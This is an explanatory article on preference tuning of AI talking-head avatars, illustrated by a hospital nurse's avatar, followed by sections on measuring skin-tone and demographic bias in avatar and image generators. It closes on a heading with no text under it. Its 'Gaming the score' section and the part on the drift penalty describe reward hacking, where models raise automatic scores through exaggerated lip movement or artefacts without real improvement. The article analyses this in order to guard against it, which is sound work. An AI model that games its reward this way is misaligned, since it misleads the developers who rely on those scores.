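The nurse's permission and the hospital's list of forbidden content still allow her avatar to say "come back tonight if you see blood" in many ways. It could nod, raise its eyebrows, keep still or smile. Preference tuning trains a model further on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better, so that it produces more of the performances they like. Five avatar projects from 2025 and 2026 describe how they did this. All five take the speech as given and tune only what the viewer sees, so their methods would not correct a voice that sounds cheerful while listing the signs of a haemorrhage.

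### From two clips to a score

Ordinary training penalizes a movement model for every departure from a recording. In *FMReward*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the stiffness of many animated 3D faces to this. Many movements suit the same sentence, but the recording contains only one. If the nurse in the recording nodded on "tonight", a model that raises its eyebrows there is penalized, although a patient would accept either.

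Asking people avoids this problem. A team takes one stretch of speech, has several models generate a performance of it, and shows a rater two of the results. Wu and colleagues collected 65,574 such comparisons, which cover 8,834 audio clips and include recorded movement as well as the output of four models. Raters chose the better performance, given the audio. They saw two at a time, rather than the four shown in some earlier projects, because facial animations are hard to tell apart. Before starting, they learned to spot typical faults, such as jitter and excessive mouth movement, and had to pass a test of ten pairs.

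Ten annotators judged the same 600 pairs and agreed on most of them, but split over others because their tastes differed. The team settled these splits by majority vote, which teaches a model the taste of whichever annotators are in the majority.

A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score r. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

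Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, tested several ways of building a reward model for video in general, not for avatars. Their annotators compared 182,000 pairs of videos and also rated each video from 1 to 5, so the team could train one reward model on the comparisons and another on the ratings. The model trained on comparisons was more accurate whatever the amount of data. People who give two clips the same rating can often still say which is better. A reward model trained only on wins and losses gave clearly different scores to many pairs that the raters had called equal, and a generator trained on those scores would be optimized for differences that people don't see.

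### The DPO loss on one pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. For a diffusion or flow model, the loss on one pair is

−log σ(−β[(e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref)])

Here w marks the clip the rater preferred (the winner) and l the one the rater rejected (the loser). A flow model trains by predicting the way back from a noisy blend to the original data. For DPO, the training program blends both clips with noise, and the model makes this prediction for each. e_w is its prediction error on the preferred clip, and e_l is its error on the rejected one. A frozen copy of the model from before tuning makes the same predictions, with errors e_w,ref and e_l,ref. The first round bracket is therefore the change tuning has made to the error on the preferred clip, and the second is the change on the rejected clip. σ is the same function as above,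 log is the natural logarithm, and β is a positive number the developers choose.

The original version of DPO, made for language models, needs the probability of each output. Getting that probability from a diffusion or flow model takes a lot of computation, so the formula uses the model's error on a clip instead, since a model that predicts a clip well is more likely to generate something like it.

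Suppose β = 2. The error on the preferred clip has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40, and the error on the rejected clip has risen from 0.55 to 0.60.

- The change on the preferred clip is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10.
- The change on the rejected clip is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05.
- The difference is −0.10 − 0.05 = −0.15, and multiplying by −β gives 0.30.
- σ(0.30) is about 0.574, and −log 0.574 is about 0.55.

Before tuning, both changes were zero, giving σ(0) = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, so the model has moved in the direction the rater wanted. Further training lowers the error on the preferred clip and raises the error on the rejected clip. This effect weakens as the gap between the two errors widens, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong.

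The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two errors, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at producing the performance that the rater liked. Suppose the error on the preferred clip had risen from 0.50 to 0.55 and the error on the rejected clip from 0.55 to 0.75. The difference would again be −0.15 and the loss again 0.55. Ki and colleagues have some protection against this because they keep the original training loss and add the DPO loss at a tenth of its weight. Their preferred clips are recordings, so the original loss directly penalises a rising error on them.

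### The penalty for drifting

β also controls how far the tuned model may move from the earlier one. DPO comes from a more general aim, which Liu and colleagues write as maximising the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model and the earlier one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. If β is large, a change in the model's behaviour has to earn a lot of reward to be worth making.

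In the worked pair, σ reaches 95% when β times the gap between the two changes in error is about 3. That requires a gap of 1.5 when β = 2, but only 0.15 when β = 20. Once σ is that high, training does little to widen the gap further. The avatar teams use much larger values of β, from 1,000 to 5,000, but they measure error in different ways, so their values can't be compared directly.

Such a penalty is needed because raters have judged only the kinds of clip that existing models produce. If the tuned model generates something very different, a high score from the reward model is unreliable. Liu and colleagues met this problem when they adapted DPO from diffusion to flow models. Their derivation gave a β that shrinks with the square of the share of real data in the blend, so for a blend that is nine-tenths noise, β falls to 1% of its full value. The model then overfitted at the noisy steps,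 which led to reward hacking, with better scores but visible artefacts. Keeping β constant made training more stable and improved every dimension they rated. A video generator also sets the overall movement during the noisy steps, so the shrinking β had weakened the penalty where overfitting could do the most damage.

There are other ways to limit how far tuning changes a model. Wu and colleagues tune their generator directly on the reward model's score, but alternate this with the original kind of training to reduce overfitting. FantasyTalking2 freezes the whole model and trains small add-on modules.

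None of these methods distinguishes good behavior from bad. If the earlier model generated avatars that smiled while giving warnings, and no rater marked it down for this, a penalty for drifting from that model helps preserve the smiling.

### Five avatar systems compared

*Avatar V* (2026), a technical report from the avatar company HeyGen's research group, describes the largest annotation operation. More than 100 freelance annotators compare generated clips for likeness, expression and lip synchronisation. HeyGen pays them bonuses for agreeing with its reviewers and reports agreement above 85%. It trains reward models on the judgements and uses them in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this method, the generator makes several clips from the same input, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. HeyGen applies a KL penalty in the GRPO training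 and also uses DPO on the annotators' pairs.

In *Hallo4*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate the output of five older models from 1 to 5 for synchronisation with the audio and for fidelity of the portrait. They averaged the two ratings and paired the best clip for each piece of audio with the worst. In *FantasyTalking2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on human judgements of only about 10,000 clips, then used it to label another 410,000 pairs.

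| System | What counted as better | Who judged | Source of the rejected clips | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Avatar V* | Likeness, expression, movement, lips, picture | HeyGen's freelancers | Generated clips that annotators liked less | Won 69–86% of comparisons with four rivals |
| Avatar Forcing (Ki and colleagues) | A recorded human reaction | Nobody | A model with no access to the user | Expression synchrony error fell from 0.042 to 0.003 |
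| Hallo4 (Cui and colleagues) | Synchronisation, portrait fidelity | Annotators | The worst of five models' clips | Lip-sync score rose from 5.33 to 5.69 |
| FantasyTalking2 (Wang and colleagues) | Movement, lips, picture | Annotators, then a reward model | Generated clips with lower scores | Viewers' rating of movement rose from 5.8 to 8.1 out of 10 |
| FMReward (Wu and colleagues) | One overall choice | Trained annotators, by majority | The clip that lost the vote | Better perceived quality |

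In every row, the team that built the system also measured the gain. The measures differ from row to row, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods.

HeyGen's win rates are the least informative about preference tuning. They compare a whole product, with a new architecture and over 100 million training clips, against products from other companies. *Avatar V* does not compare the model before and after the preference stage, so that stage may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. The product comparisons were also fairly small, with 40 to 70 cases per rival.

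The preference of more than 80% for Avatar Forcing, mentioned earlier, has a similar limitation. It comes from 42 people who watched 12 sets of videos, and the competitor was the team's own reconstruction of INFP, a system whose code isn't public. The comparison of the model before and after tuning is more useful. The synchrony error in the table measures how far the correlation between the user's and the avatar's expressions differs from the correlation in recorded conversations, and after tuning almost no difference remained. Tuning took only 5,000 training steps, after two million steps of ordinary training. "Preference" is a loose term for this method, because the training pairs were built on the assumption that a recorded listener always reacted well, and nobody was asked which reaction they preferred.

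Cui and colleagues provide a cleaner test of human preferences. Training on their 20,000 pairs raised the lip-sync score by about 7% and brought the distribution of facial expressions about 10% closer to that of real video. Supervised fine-tuning with equivalent data, which teaches a model to imitate examples without comparing them, raised the lip-sync score by only 1%. When the team used every pair in which one clip had a higher average mark, the gain in lip synchronisation almost disappeared and the gain in expression fell by more than half. Small differences in marks are probably unreliable, so a hospital tuning its own avatar would do better with a few clear comparisons than with many doubtful ones.

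Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that viewers notice the effect, because they kept an existing model frozen and added only the tuned modules. Twenty-four people rated both versions from 0 to 10. Ratings rose from 5.82 to 8.14 for movement, from 6.81 to 7.96 for lip synchronisation, and from 6.71 to 8.42 for picture quality. These are big improvements, but the starting model was weak. In tests by Cui's team, its lip synchronisation was among the worst of any system.

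Wang's team also studied conflicting preferences. A clip with better movement often has worse lip sync, and a model trained on a combined judgement tends to learn whatever is easiest. The researchers therefore trained one small module for each dimension, then a gate that sets each module's influence at every layer of the network and every step of generation. Ordinary DPO achieved nearly all of the new method's improvement in one standard measure of video quality, but only about half of its improvement in the lip-sync score. This fits the explanation that picture quality is easier to learn. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because ordinary DPO learned only from the 18,000 pairs in which one clip won on every dimension, while the separate modules learned from 410,000 pairs.

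### Over-smiling

None of the five projects counts smiles, so nobody has shown directly that preference tuning makes avatars smile too much. The closest evidence is from Ki and colleagues, who report that their tuned avatar smiles more broadly when the user smiles and treat this as an improvement.

Their measurements give some reason for concern. The variance of the avatar's movement rose from 1.41 before tuning to 1.73 afterwards, compared with 1.66 for recorded people. On a separate index of how many different kinds of expression and pose appear, the tuned avatar scored 2.44 and the recorded people 3.97. The tuned avatar therefore moved slightly more than a person does, but with less variety. This is consistent with an avatar repeating a few large expressions, although the figures don't show which expressions those were.

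The way teams collect preferences could easily make this worse. Raters comparing two short clips will tend to notice the livelier one, and they won't know if the listener has just coughed up blood. A patient who watches that face for ten minutes may find it tiring. Rewarding the time people spend with an avatar would add a commercial reason to keep it charming.

A hospital could counter this by having raters compare deliveries of actual warnings, showing them the patient's question first, and asking which expression suits the situation instead of which clip is better. It would also need pairs in which raters prefer the calmer performance, because a model can't learn restraint from data in which they always prefer the livelier one.

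### Loss of identity

Tuning can also make an avatar look less like the person it depicts. Avatar Forcing's face-similarity score fell from 0.854 to 0.833 after DPO. The score uses a face-recognition network to compare each generated face with the original portrait.

The fall in face similarity could come from richer movement, from a change in the face itself, or from both. A moving face looks less like a still portrait, even when it belongs to the same person, and the recordings of the real people scored only 0.796. On data like those that Ki and colleagues used, rewarding face similarity alone would therefore reward keeping the face still. HeyGen's tests don't show the same effect, as real footage scored 0.861, more than any of the generated videos.

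Likeness also includes manner, which a face-recognition score doesn't measure. *Avatar V* treats a person's speaking rhythm and habitual expressions as part of their identity and copies them from a reference video. Raters who have never met the nurse can compare a clip with such a video, but if they are asked only which clip looks more natural, they may prefer a pleasant, average manner to her rather dry one. Tuning on thousands of these comparisons could give her avatar that average manner. Her colleagues would notice the change sooner than a paid annotator, so the hospital should ask a few of them to compare clips from before and after tuning.

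### Gaming the score

Reward gaming means that a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. Lip synchronisation scores show this risk. The usual measure is the confidence of SyncNet, a network that judges whether a mouth and a soundtrack belong together. Hallo4 scored 9.16 on one set of talking heads, against 8.98 for real video. Avatar V scored 8.97, against 7.93 for real video. Real speakers are already in sync with their own speech, so the excess must come from something other than better synchronisation.

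Wang and colleagues identify a likely cause in SyncNet's confidence score, which tends to be higher for exaggerated lip movements, whereas their annotators preferred natural ones. Even with the best cut-off, the score matched the annotators' verdicts on only 72% of test clips. If developers used it as the main reward, they would probably get an avatar that exaggerates its lip movements. Part of the problem existed before preference tuning, since Hallo4 already scored higher than real video on a second dataset before DPO, by 5.33 to 4.55. Tuning then raised its score to 5.69, while the other measures improved too.

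Automatic scores for picture quality have the same weakness. In HeyGen's tests, Google's Veo 3.1 scored 4.95, while real footage scored 4.75. *Avatar V* suggests that excessive sharpening inflated Veo's score. That may well be right, but HeyGen's own model also scored higher than real footage, at 4.85.

A reward model trained on human judgements is harder to exploit, but it still makes mistakes. FantasyTalking2's reward model agreed with annotators on 92.5% of test clips for movement, 86.9% for lip sync and 94.7% for picture quality. If it made errors at the same rate when it labelled the 100,000 lip-sync pairs, about 13,000 of them would be mislabelled. Such errors mostly cancel out if they are random, but not if they are systematic. For example, if the reward model consistently scored wide mouths higher, the generator would learn to generate wide mouths.

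Scores can also be wrong because they depend on information that should be irrelevant. Liu and colleagues found that a common reward model design scores the same video's picture quality differently when the accompanying text changes. They fixed this by computing the scores for picture and movement before the model processes the text. An avatar needs some scores that take the text into account and some that don't, because the words affect whether an expression is suitable but not whether the image is sharp.

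As a safeguard, developers can have human raters who play no part in the training data judge the model at intervals. If the reward model's score keeps rising while these people's ratings stay flat or fall, the developers should stop training and go back to an earlier version. The raters should see long clips as well as short ones, since exaggerated mouth movements may look impressively clear in a clip of only five seconds.

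### What the rewards leave out

Taken together, the five avatar projects reward the following qualities.

| Quality | Projects that reward it |
|---|---|
| Likeness to the depicted person | *Avatar V* |
| Natural movement | *Avatar V*, Wang and colleagues |
| Natural or lively expression | *Avatar V*, Cui and colleagues, Ki and colleagues |
| Expression that fits what the speech says | Cui and colleagues |
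| Lips in time with the speech | *Avatar V*, Cui and colleagues, Wang and colleagues |
| Body in time with the rhythm | Cui and colleagues |
| Picture quality | *Avatar V*, Cui and colleagues, Wang and colleagues |
| Reaction to the user | Ki and colleagues |
| Overall preference, given the audio | Wu and colleagues |

No row concerns safety, fairness or the wishes of the depicted person, though a few come close. Matching the expression to the speech would help with the smile during a warning, but Hallo4's annotators gave a single score for this, naturalness and rendering quality, so a clip that looked good could score well despite an unsuitable expression. A good likeness helps avoid misrepresenting the nurse, but it has nothing to do with whether she agreed to appear. If somebody used her avatar to sell a fake cancer cure, a better likeness would harm her more.

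*Avatar V* does address some of these matters outside the rewards. HeyGen verifies consent, lets the people depicted request removal of their likeness, and checks content with software and human moderators. It also says that it balanced the demographic groups in part of its training data. The company evidently leaves consent and content to rules and moderators, and the performance to annotators' taste. It doesn't explain this division, and it is reasonable to ask whether the aims missing from the rewards should be added to them.

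### Further rewards or hard limits

The case for further rewards is stronger than it may look. Much of what matters in an avatar's behaviour is a question of degree. No one can write a rule for how grave a face should be when it mentions a blood clot, but most people can say which of two faces is more suitable, and preference tuning is designed to learn from such judgements. Preference tuning also adds no delay, because the model learns the behaviour in advance. This matters in a live system like AVTR-1, where there is almost no time to inspect an expression and replace it. FantasyTalking2 also provides some evidence that a dimension can be added without ruining the others, at least when the dimensions are as ordinary as lip movement and picture quality.

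Adding rewards together lets a high mark on one make up for a low mark on another. Hallo4 averages two marks. Suppose one were for natural delivery and the other for staying within the nurse's terms. A clip with marks of 5 and 1 would average 3 and beat a clip with marks of 3 and 2, so the model would learn to prefer the more natural clip even though it strayed further from her terms. If consent had more weight, it would take a larger gain in delivery to offset a violation, but the two could still be traded. Liu and colleagues offer a method that lets users choose the weights while a video is being made. This is convenient for someone who cares more about movement than sharpness, but a user could also set the weight of a safety reward to zero.

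Rewards also make bad outputs rarer without eliminating them. In theory, the best model under a KL penalty gives each output its earlier probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 1 answer in 100 shows something forbidden and the reward model always scores such answers five points below the rest. With β = 1, the factor is e^(−5), or about 0.007, and the rate falls to roughly 7 in 100,000. With β = 2, it falls only to about 83 in 100,000. Either rate would be excellent for awkward nods, but not for sexual images of real people.

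Consent poses a more basic problem because it isn't visible in a clip. Two videos of the nurse could be identical, one made last year with her agreement and the other after she withdrew it. Neither a rater nor a reward model that receives only the video and sound could tell them apart. Information about her consent is in the hospital's records. Her consent can also change overnight, and the hospital can switch off an avatar in a minute, whereas retraining a model takes much longer.

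Hard limits have a weakness too, because the system has to detect when the avatar is about to break one. Checking whether a permission has expired only requires looking up a date, but a rule against smiling during a warning needs one program to recognise warnings and another to recognise smiles. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in only about 90% of cases. Such a rule constrains the avatar no more reliably than a reward would, and it might also stop the avatar from giving a frightened patient a kind look at the end.

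The choice between a limit and a reward should depend on how one can tell that something has gone wrong. When a record can show this, as with the nurse's permission, its expiry date and the approved medical text, the hospital should use a limit outside the model that no score can override. Sexual images of real people also need limits, even though detection is imperfect, because no gain in quality could justify making them. Seriousness, warmth and tact are better suited to rewards, with human testing to check what the model has learned.

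The two approaches can also work together. Before training, the hospital could remove every pair in which the preferred clip breaks one of its rules. The model would then never learn from a pair that favors breaking the rules, but the limits outside the model would still have to block any forbidden performances it produced.

At 20 seconds a pair, the nurse would need about 111 hours to rate a dataset the size of Hallo4's, which has 20,000 pairs. A more realistic way to include her taste is to have her review a few hundred clips after tuning and give her a veto over mannerisms she dislikes, even if other raters voted for them.

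Fairness doesn't fit either approach well, because it is a property of many clips taken together. A rater who compares two performances of the same sentence can't see that the avatar works less well in another language or with a darker face. Suppose viewers find 90% of English clips and 70% of Arabic clips acceptable, and tuning raises these figures to 98% and 72%. The average improves from 80% to 85%, but the gap grows from 20 points to 26. A developer who tracks only the average reward will count this as a success, so each group needs its own measurement and minimum.

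## Measuring and correcting skin-tone and ethnic bias in appearance

An avatar system can treat ethnic groups unequally in two ways. It can misrender a real person, for instance by making a dark-skinned nurse several shades lighter than she is. It can also show some groups far more often than others when it invents faces. For example, a hospital that asks for "a nurse" may get young white faces nearly every time.

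Anyone can spot a misrendered avatar by comparing it with the person it depicts. A skew in which groups a generator depicts shows up only across hundreds of images, each of which may look good on its own. Fixing one fault doesn't fix the other, since a generator that depicts groups in balanced proportions could still lighten a person's skin in their avatar.

### ΔE and ITA

Both common measures start from CIELAB, a colour space designed to match human vision. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. a* runs from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. The colour difference ΔE is the distance between two colours in this space:

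ΔE = √[(L₂ − L₁)² + (a₂ − a₁)² + (b₂ − b₁)²]

*True to Tone?* (Schneider, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) interprets the result using thresholds from colour science. People don't notice a colour difference (ΔE) of up to 1, notice one of 1 to 2 only if they look closely, and notice one of 2 to 10 at a glance. Above 10, the two colours are plainly different.

The Individual Typology Angle (ITA) places a single colour on a scale from dark to light:

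ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Suppose the nurse's skin has L* = 40 and b* = 18. Then (40 − 50)/18 is −0.556, and her ITA is about −29°. If the renderer raises L* to 46 and leaves a* and b* unchanged, the fraction becomes −0.222 and the ITA about −12.5°. ΔE is 6, so her colleagues would notice at once. Researchers usually sort ITA into six classes, and −29° and −12.5° both fall in the fifth, so a test that counted only class changes would miss the error.

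ITA shows whether the avatar came out too light or too dark, which ΔE doesn't, but it leaves out redness. A render that raised only a*, by 6 points, would make the nurse look flushed without changing her ITA. ITA also doesn't change evenly with lightness. Raising L* from 70 to 76 at the same b* changes ITA by about 7°, less than half the 16.5° in the nurse's case, although ΔE is 6 both times. A hospital should ask its vendor for both ΔE and ITA.

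### From a photograph to a MetaHuman

Schneider and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on avatars, using 827 photographs from the Chicago Face Database and its extensions. The main set has 597 people who describe themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or White, and the extensions add 88 multiracial people and 142 people recruited in Delhi. The photographers controlled the lighting but did not calibrate the colours.

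The team extracted each person's skin colour in four ways. The simplest averages the colour of two squares on the cheeks. Another sorts the pixels of the whole face into five clusters by colour and averages the three lightest, weighted by size. The other two repeat these procedures after TRUST, an existing model, has estimated the lighting from the whole scene and removed it. This leaves the albedo, the skin's colour independent of the lighting.

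They then recoloured the skin of one MetaHuman, a ready-made realistic character for the game engine Unreal, using two methods. The choice between these methods made no significant difference. They rendered the character under a frontal studio light, a "Paramount" portrait light and a reconstruction of the light in the original photograph. Combining four extraction methods, two recolouring methods, three lights and 827 people produced 19,848 images.

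| Class | ITA of the person | Median ITA error |
|---|---|---|
| I (lightest) | above 55° | 12.1° |
| II | 41° to 55° | 14.5° |
| III | 28° to 41° | 17.4° |
| IV | 10° to 28° | 22.6° |
| V | −30° to 10° | 31.2° |
| VI (darkest) | below −30° | 49.4° |

Most errors for the darkest class were towards lighter skin, and few of its members stayed in their class after rendering. Removing the estimated lighting first cut the median error in class VI from 56.5° to 42.3° for the cheek method and from 56.9° to 37.3° for the whole-face method. Across all skin tones, median ΔE fell from 12.7 to 4.9 for the cheek method and from 9.7 to 3.8 for the whole-face method.

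The light in the virtual scene mattered even more. For class VI, the median error was 11.4° under the reconstructed light, 46.6° under the Paramount light and 53.9° under the frontal one. For the two lightest classes, the error was about the same under all three. Most avatar makers will never reconstruct the light of the original photograph, because they want to place their characters in other settings, such as a showroom or a reception desk, so the larger errors for dark skin will be the common case.

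Some of this gradient comes from the ITA measure itself, which changes fastest around L* = 50, a range that dark skin passes through when it is lightened. That can't explain why the same group of people has five times the error under one light as under another. The comparison of extraction methods has a more awkward problem, because the team also used the methods being compared to measure the colours of the photographs and renders. A method that discounts lighting will tend to give a smaller difference between two pictures in different light, whether or not viewers would see a smaller difference, so TRUST's advantage may be somewhat overstated. The test also covers only one renderer, and no human judged the results.

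It doesn't apply directly to AVTR-1 either, which animates a photograph instead of lighting a 3D model. The hospital would have to compare the nurse's skin with her photograph, and the photograph with the generated frames. Including a colour chart in the photograph makes the first comparison much easier.

### Dark skin and dim light

The colour of a pixel is roughly albedo multiplied by light. Skin that reflects 60% of the light gives the same pixel under half-strength light as skin that reflects 30% does under full-strength light. It's often impossible to tell the two apart from a photograph of the face alone. A model trained mostly on light-skinned faces will tend to estimate light skin in dim light.

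Zeng and Kalantari (2024), in *Analyzing and Improving the Skin Tone Consistency and Bias*, traced the damage this did in an earlier generation of systems, which generated a 3D face and let the user change its lighting. They focused on NeRFFaceLighting, which makes an albedo image and a shading image and multiplies them. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learned to tell generated faces from real photographs, and the generator learned to fool it. The discriminator also received an estimate of the lighting in each photograph as nine numbers, one for the overall brightness and eight for how the light varies with direction.

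The lighting estimates depended on skin colour. Zeng and Kalantari took 100 photographs each of people with fair, medium, tan and dark skin. The estimator generally assigned dimmer light to the dark-skinned people, and the other eight lighting numbers for this group formed a separate cluster even more clearly than brightness did. The generator had to reproduce this link between lighting and skin colour in the training data, so it learned to make skin dark through shading. As a result, a fair face turned dark when a user lit it with lighting taken from a photograph of a dark-skinned person. The albedo images also drifted towards light skin, because the shading was already producing the dark faces.

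The repair divides all nine numbers by the brightness and then shifts the remaining ones for dark-skinned people so that their statistics match everyone else's:

l′ = (l − μ_d)/σ_d × σ_n + μ_n

Here l is one lighting number, μ_d and σ_d are its mean and standard deviation over photographs of dark-skinned people, and μ_n and σ_n are the same statistics for everyone else. If l is one standard deviation above the mean for dark-skinned people, l′ is one standard deviation above the mean for everyone else. This assumes that both groups were, on the whole, photographed in the same kinds of light, which is plausible for a large set of photographs from the web but could fail if the two groups' photographs came from different sources.

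To test the repair, Zeng and Kalantari relit 100 fair-skinned faces with 100 lightings each and scored how well the skin tone was preserved, with 1 as perfect. The repair raised the average only from 0.970 to 0.975, but it raised the worst score from 0.44 to 0.64. Dividing by brightness alone gave an average of 0.965, slightly worse than no repair, so the bias in the other eight numbers had to be corrected separately. The repaired system's albedo images also came closer to the mix of skin colours in the generator it was built on. One weakness is that they used CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with text, both to sort the training photographs by skin tone and to grade the results, so the test would miss any skin-tone differences that CLIP can't detect.

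### What has happened since

Later systems have worked around the ambiguity more than they have solved it. *WildCap* (Han, Ming and colleagues, 2025) recovers a face's albedo from half a minute of phone video in ordinary light, but it assumes that a person or another program supplies the subject's skin tone. It then starts from the most similar face in its library and adjusts the colour to match. The assumption is explicit, and it's easy to meet for a consenting nurse, who can hold a colour chart or point to a swatch. If a program estimates the tone from a photograph, though, the same ambiguity may return.

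The library behind *WildCap* holds 48 detailed scans, of 33 Caucasians, nine African Americans and six Asians. Such scans are expensive and come from a light stage, a rig that photographs a face under many controlled lights. *SynthLight* (2025), which relights portraits with a model trained on synthetic faces, reports that two rival systems trained on light-stage data alter skin tones. Adding light-stage scans to SynthLight's own training data improved fine detail but also introduced the scans' biases into the model.

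For *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization*, Marquez-Balduque, Rodríguez-Pardo and Lopez-Moreno (2026) photographed five facial regions of 45 people from across the Monk scale, a set of ten skin shades. They used a consumer camera and a projector in a dark room, and corrected the colours against a chart. Projected stripes of light show how far light travels under the skin before it comes out. Rendering skin in a game engine requires that distance, and according to work that Schneider and colleagues cite, the industry has mostly tuned it on light skin.

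Their errors, by group, show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Monk shades | FLIP (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (lightest) | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.615 | 28.6 |
| 4–6 | 0.093 | 0.088 | 0.614 | 28.7 |
| 7–10 (darkest) | 0.077 | 0.115 | 0.503 | 29.7 |

FLIP, PSNR, LPIPS and SSIM are all standard measures of how closely one image matches another. The method works best on dark skin when measured by FLIP and PSNR, but worst when measured by LPIPS and SSIM. PSNR depends on the absolute size of pixel errors, which tend to be small when the whole picture is dark, so a vendor could quite easily use it to show equal treatment. Marquez-Balduque and colleagues suggest that SSIM reacts too strongly to changes of brightness in shadow. A buyer who sees only one of these scores should ask for the other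 three.

### Likeness, lips and tracking

Looking like oneself depends on more than skin colour. *Envisage* (2026), which edits photographs of faces to preview plastic surgery, reports how closely the edited faces match the originals for each skin tone, as measured by a face-recognition network. The average similarity was 0.876 for the medium shades, Monk 5 and 6, and 0.793 for shade 7. But only four people had shade 7, and nobody had 9 or 10, so the difference is only a reason to investigate further.

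Even with more people, a low score might come from the recognition network rather than the avatar. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) studied how well such networks match two photographs of the same woman. Choosing photographs with a similar distribution of brightness cut the gap between Caucasian and African American women by up to 57.6%. A team testing avatars can allow for this by first scoring two real photographs of each person, then measuring how far the avatar's score falls below that baseline.

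It is harder to tell whether lips move equally well on all faces. *THEval* (2025) scored 85,000 videos from 17 talking-head models for quality, naturalness and synchronisation, but its headline results concern the models, not the people shown. The nearest test by ethnicity is *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026), which paired the same audio with lip-synced faces of different ethnicity and gender. Speech recognisers that also use video gave different results depending on the face. This is a finding about the recognisers, but it might partly reflect the avatars, since the lip-sync software could have drawn some mouths worse than others. The paper lists wrong mouth movements among its limitations.

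A direct comparison of lip movement or face tracking across ethnic groups may exist, but it isn't prominent. It would be easy to run. One could play the same recordings through avatars of people from each group, measure how far the mouth opens in every frame, and compare that with video of those people saying the same words. The tester should also count the frames in which the tracker loses the face, because a system that drops difficult frames will otherwise look better than it is. An automatic synchronisation score wouldn't be enough on its own, because the network that produces it might work less well on some faces.

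### Who appears when nobody specifies

Invented faces have no original to compare with, and the evidence on them comes from still images. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) audited eight image models, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They asked each model for "a photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", and then for the same portrait with one of six emotions added. Each model generated 1,000 faces for each of the seven prompts, 56,000 in total. A classifier called FairFace assigned each face a gender, an age group and one of four racial groups: White, Black, Asian (East and South-East Asian) and a remainder.

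In the plain portraits, more than 80% of the faces from three of the models were White, while White people make up about 11% of the world's population by the team's estimate. In six models, more than 80% of the faces were between the ages of 20 and 39, and people over 60 were almost absent. The last two columns below cover Black girls and women under 40. The "expected" share is calculated from the model's own proportions for age, gender and race, assuming the three are independent.

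| Model | Under 40 | Female | Black | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 78.5% | 36.0% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Proteus | 91.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 97.4% | 17.2% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| SANA | 100.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hunyuan | 94.9% | 82.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen | 82.1% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Kolors | 93.0% | 46.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
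| Wan2.1 | 98.1% | 47.2% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| World | 62.7% | 49.7% | 16.9% | 5.3% | |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is the worrying case because an audit of race alone would miss its bias. Black faces make up 13.9% of its output, fairly close to the world figure, but hardly any of them are young women. Even Wan2.1, the only model to exceed the world figure for young Black women, generates fewer of them than its overall proportions by race, age and gender imply.

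A model's country of origin explained little of its bias. About 90% of the faces Hunyuan made were Asian, but most of the Chinese models over-produced White faces much as the Western ones did, and writing the prompt in Chinese raised the White share in three of the four. Chinese prompts also cut Kolors's share of female faces from 46.2% to 0.3%, a change that testing only in English would have missed.

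The audit covered models from 2023 to 2025 and left out closed commercial systems, which may well behave differently, so a hospital needs to test the model it plans to use.

### Requested emotions change who appears

Emotion words in a prompt should change only a face's expression, but they also changed the age, ethnicity and gender of the people generated. Averaged over the eight models, "angry" cut the share of faces aged 20 to 39 from 80.3% to 40.4% and raised the share aged 40 to 59 from 7.5% to 53.8%. "Disgusted" raised the share of White faces from 49.0% to 81.4% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%. All four negative emotions produced more men.

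Wei and colleagues measure these shifts with total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. Averaged over gender, race and age, the TVD from the plain prompt was 0.17 for happy faces, 0.24 for sad, 0.27 for surprised, 0.31 for fearful, 0.38 for disgusted and 0.48 for angry. They suspect that the training pictures and captions link certain emotions to certain kinds of people, though they couldn't inspect most of the training data to check.

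This matters to anyone who designs an avatar by prompt. If the hospital asks for "a concerned nurse" to deliver warnings and "a cheerful nurse" to say goodbye, the two prompts may produce nurses from different demographic groups, and a patient may notice that the bad news always comes from an older white man. The audit didn't test the word "concerned", but the precaution is easy. The hospital should choose a face from a plain portrait and leave the expressions to the motion model.

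### World, local or equal proportions

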